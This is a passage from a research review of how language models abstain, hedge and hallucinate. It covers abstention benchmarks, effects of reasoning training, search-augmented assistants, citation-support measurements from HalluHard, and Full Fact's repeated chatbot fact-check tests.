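I-CALM greatly reduced errors while keeping most of the right answers. But under these payoffs, answering earns more than abstaining only if a model is more than 70% likely to be right. Only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, so it would have earned more by abstaining on every question. The simple instruction to say "I don't know" earned the most points, although it made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right.

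The same simple instruction affected other models differently. Llama 3 8B abstained on 99.8% of questions, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%. On average across the three models, I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones better than a confidence cutoff did, though not for GPT-5 mini.

Zong and colleagues found that the announced payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect of the prompt's three parts. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns, which would explain why models responded to the payoff but not to thresholds. Open-rubric evaluations could use the follow-up guess from I-CALM to measure how many right answers a model withholds at each threshold.

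### Does reasoning training reduce abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions without a definite answer. One question gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg per kilogram and asks for the dose without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at recognizing such questions. Two models trained for reasoning abstained on them 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. The two reasoning models often made up the missing information, even after writing in their reasoning that it was missing.

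*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the pattern with newer models. Across six pairs of models, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, relative to their ability to answer, than versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. Penalizing reasoning after that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average, shortened the reasoning by 44% and largely preserved accuracy on answerable questions.

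Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models to respond as they would if the prompt told them to abstain on unanswerable questions. They used only one training question, which asked for the cost of a payphone call but left out the initial rate. After ten training steps, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%, and the improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Training on the same question with the missing rate restored did not improve abstention.

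In newer experiments, reasoning models could often detect that information was missing, and a little training was enough to make them act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues had concluded that reasoning models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty, but these results make that unlikely.

However, these experiments mostly concern questions that lack information rather than facts that a model lacks. A model can notice that a rate is missing by reading the question carefully, but careful reading won't reveal whether it can recall who invented a chili recipe. Beam's results are more relevant to knowledge gaps, and suggest that training can prevent much of the extra guessing that comes with longer reasoning.

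### Longer answers

To make long responses more accurate, Kang and colleagues used a reward model, a second model that estimates how accurate a response is. Training a model to replace a whole biography with "I don't know" would discard the details it does know. Reward models also make mistakes about unfamiliar subjects, and they found that overestimates of accuracy did more harm than underestimates. Training reward models to avoid overestimates made biographies and plot summaries more accurate than standard methods did.

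These experiments also illustrate how training can produce simple answers. A model fine-tuned on texts that omit unfamiliar details gives shorter responses with fewer errors, while one fine-tuned on texts that include such details fills its responses with false ones. A model may therefore write a short biography of an obscure person because it was trained to leave out unfamiliar details. The reader would see only a short biography, with no admission of ignorance.

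### Removing facts from pretraining

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took the opposite approach and tried to keep models from learning facts. Before pretraining, they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184. The resulting models, with up to 3 billion parameters, could recall almost no facts. When someone asks a question, software makes the same kind of replacement in the question and any supplied passages, then restores the names in the answer.

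When answering from retrieved Wikipedia passages, a 1.7-billion-parameter model of this kind scored 63.4 on TriviaQA, compared with 52.8 for an otherwise identical model trained on the original text. It also abstained on 17% of questions instead of 10%. The advantage remained when the passages lacked the needed evidence, which suggests that stored facts can interfere with a model's use of documents. Both models were small and trained on far less text than commercial ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether a large assistant would benefit from storing fewer facts.

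## Assistants in use: search tools, conversations and fact-checks

Most of the tests described so far made models answer from memory, but many assistants can search the web. For short questions whose answers are easy to find online, search fills most of the gaps. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, while GPT-4o Search Preview, a version with web search, reached 90% (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, *HalluHard*, 2026). GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1%. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so there is little room for improvement.

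When an assistant searches, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds passages from them to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then read a fact in the prompt instead of recalling it, so search can help whether or not the model has stored that fact.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a newsletter article about tests of six models on BBC news stories, describes three steps that a model must get right: interpreting the question, finding a suitable document and extracting the answer. A wrong name in the question can cause errors in the first step, and poor training in the document's language can cause errors in the last. An assistant that chooses when to search must also recognize when it needs to.

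### Where search fails on obscure topics

Search can't help much if nobody has published a reliable page on the subject. In a trial, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some chatbots corrected their answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept giving wrong ones.

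These claims had few sources because they were new. An obscure topic can have few sources for much longer, since fact-checkers may never write about it. Sources that do exist may also be hard to read, such as the PDF tables that hold most Nigerian statistics. Fan and colleagues report that the models they tested could not open PDFs directly from search results.

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer and not search at all. This could be common, judging by a study in which Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and the same kinds of questions about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to give false answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a little-known item leaves some trace in the training text, which makes the model more likely to guess.

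This supports the idea that partly familiar subjects can be riskier than wholly unknown ones, at least for models that often abstain. It is also consistent with Jung and Gonen's finding that abstention rates on rare and invented subjects are correlated, since the two rates can rise and fall together even if one stays higher.

Fan and colleagues didn't measure when assistants choose to search, but that choice can affect accuracy. Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions on a rare subject. It answers 40 from memory and gets 20 wrong, then searches for the other 60 and gets 6 wrong. A perfect search engine would prevent only 6 of the 26 errors, and the other 20 would remain unless the assistant searched more often.

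A model can also misuse the documents it finds, and having documents doesn't remove the need for good calibration, at least in small models. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B questions with relevant documents and measured its confidence in each answer by the average probability of the answer's words. The expected calibration error was 0.318, mostly from overconfidence, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 80%. The model also abstained on some questions that it answered correctly in most other attempts. Training that penalized confident errors more heavily reduced the average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

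### Real sources, unsupported claims

HalluHard tests longer answers in conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. Another language model reads each conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so the tested model answers three times. The prompts include an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

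For the three subjects other than programming, software extracts claims from each answer and checks a sample of five. It searches for the cited source in up to five rounds and can open full texts, including PDFs. A language model then judges whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for a claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. But the benchmark requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed this error.

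Programming answers rarely cite sources, so another model checks each whole answer for packages, functions or other code elements that don't exist. One such error makes the answer count as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
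| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus 4.5 on programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

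These rates count a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination, so they do not measure the share of false statements. A model that had to cite sources from memory would often get them wrong. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the source was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose source was real but did not support them.

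| Model, research questions | Wrong or invented source | Real source that doesn't support the claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the wrong and invented sources for both models. But about the same share of GPT-5.2's claims still cited a real source that didn't support them. Opus 4.5 improved much more on this measure, perhaps because its sources were easier to read rather than because it read them more carefully. It cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are mainly available as PDFs. A model can therefore score better by choosing easier sources, even if a specialist would prefer the papers.

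Long conversations can introduce further errors. On the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and models repeated 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers. On programming, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions narrowed the task. Because an assistant can rely on its own earlier mistakes, starting a new conversation may be a better check than asking a follow-up question.

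The automated judge is fairly reliable. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of sources and 92.5% of contents, and the judge agreed with their shared verdicts on 97.0% and 87.9%. But if all the judge's disagreements on content went in the same direction, the rate of unsupported claims could be wrong by about 12 percentage points.

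The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5.2 had an average rate of 58.8%, down from 71.8% for GPT-5.

### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact followed its trial with a benchmark of ordinary information questions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains the public interest in such testing by citing Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the generated answers in most Google searches.

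The first results appeared in October 2026 in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Fact-checkers and data scientists had asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* lists the number of models as five. For the first report, the team manually reviewed repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

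The team assessed whether answers were accurate, up to date, consistent and balanced, and whether they cited good sources and communicated uncertainty. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. The report's subtitle calls this a "confidence problem". An old figure is much less harmful if the answer includes its date and a warning that it may have changed.

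Several models also gave the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, although rules often differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A model may lack information about the rules for Northern Ireland, or it may have treated the reader as being in England and simplified the answer.

Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. A chatbot that answers a question correctly on 80% of days will be wrong on about 14 days in ten weeks.

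If a model gives different answers to the same question in a closed-book test, that suggests it is guessing. A chatbot with search may also change its answer because a new page has appeared, the search engine has reordered its results, or the company has updated the product. Asking the question ten times on the same day and saving the pages the chatbot retrieved would help distinguish these causes.

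### Errors of search and errors of knowledge

Other tests of assistants report high error rates, but they measure different things. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found problems in around 45% of responses, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

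Neither NewsGuard's test nor Full Fact's can give an error rate for questions in general. NewsGuard used only ten false claims, all already spreading online. If the claims were weighted equally, one that every chatbot repeated would add 10 percentage points to the overall rate. Full Fact repeated its questions daily, which shows how stable an answer is, but 70 answers to one question cover only one topic.

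Tests of finished products also rarely show why an answer is wrong. Which?, a British consumer organization, asked assistants about money and gave them accuracy scores of 58% to 67%. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT directed people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. In each case, the assistant might have answered from memory, found an old page, or found current information and still given the outdated answer.

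Researchers could narrow down the cause by asking each question with search off, with search on, and with a page containing the right answer in the prompt.

| Search off | Search on | Right page supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Search filled a knowledge gap |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The assistant didn't search, or didn't find a good page |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model misread or ignored the page |
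| Right | Wrong | Right | Search replaced a correct answer with a wrong one |

Researchers would need to ask each question several times, because a single right or wrong answer could be luck. They would also need to use the same model throughout, which is difficult with a chatbot whose developer changes it without notice.

### Do users notice uncertainty?

People who use chatbots for political information mostly trust the answers. In a British survey for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), 87% of these users said chatbots were more accurate than inaccurate. Chatbots also increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did, so much of this trust may be justified on widely covered topics. But people who found chatbots inaccurate may have stopped using them for politics, which would raise the figure.

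The survey measured people's general impressions, not whether they noticed or acted on a hedge in a particular answer. The *LoGU* study also had people rate biographies rather than rely on them.

Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same answers with no hedge, with a general disclaimer, or with a hedge on the doubtful detail, and recording which answers they accepted or checked. The test would need both right and wrong answers. Suppose people accept 80% of both kinds without hedges. If hedges reduce this to 50% for wrong answers and 75% for right ones, they help people choose what to check. If acceptance falls to 50% for both, hedges have only made people more suspicious of answers in general.

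Sadi and colleagues found that three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge, so even attentive users would get no warning of those errors. Citations can add to the problem because a link makes a claim look verified. When models used search to answer HalluHard's research questions, 49% of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a real source were not supported by that source, compared with 24% of Opus 4.5's. To catch these errors, a user would have to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, because confirming that the source exists is not enough.
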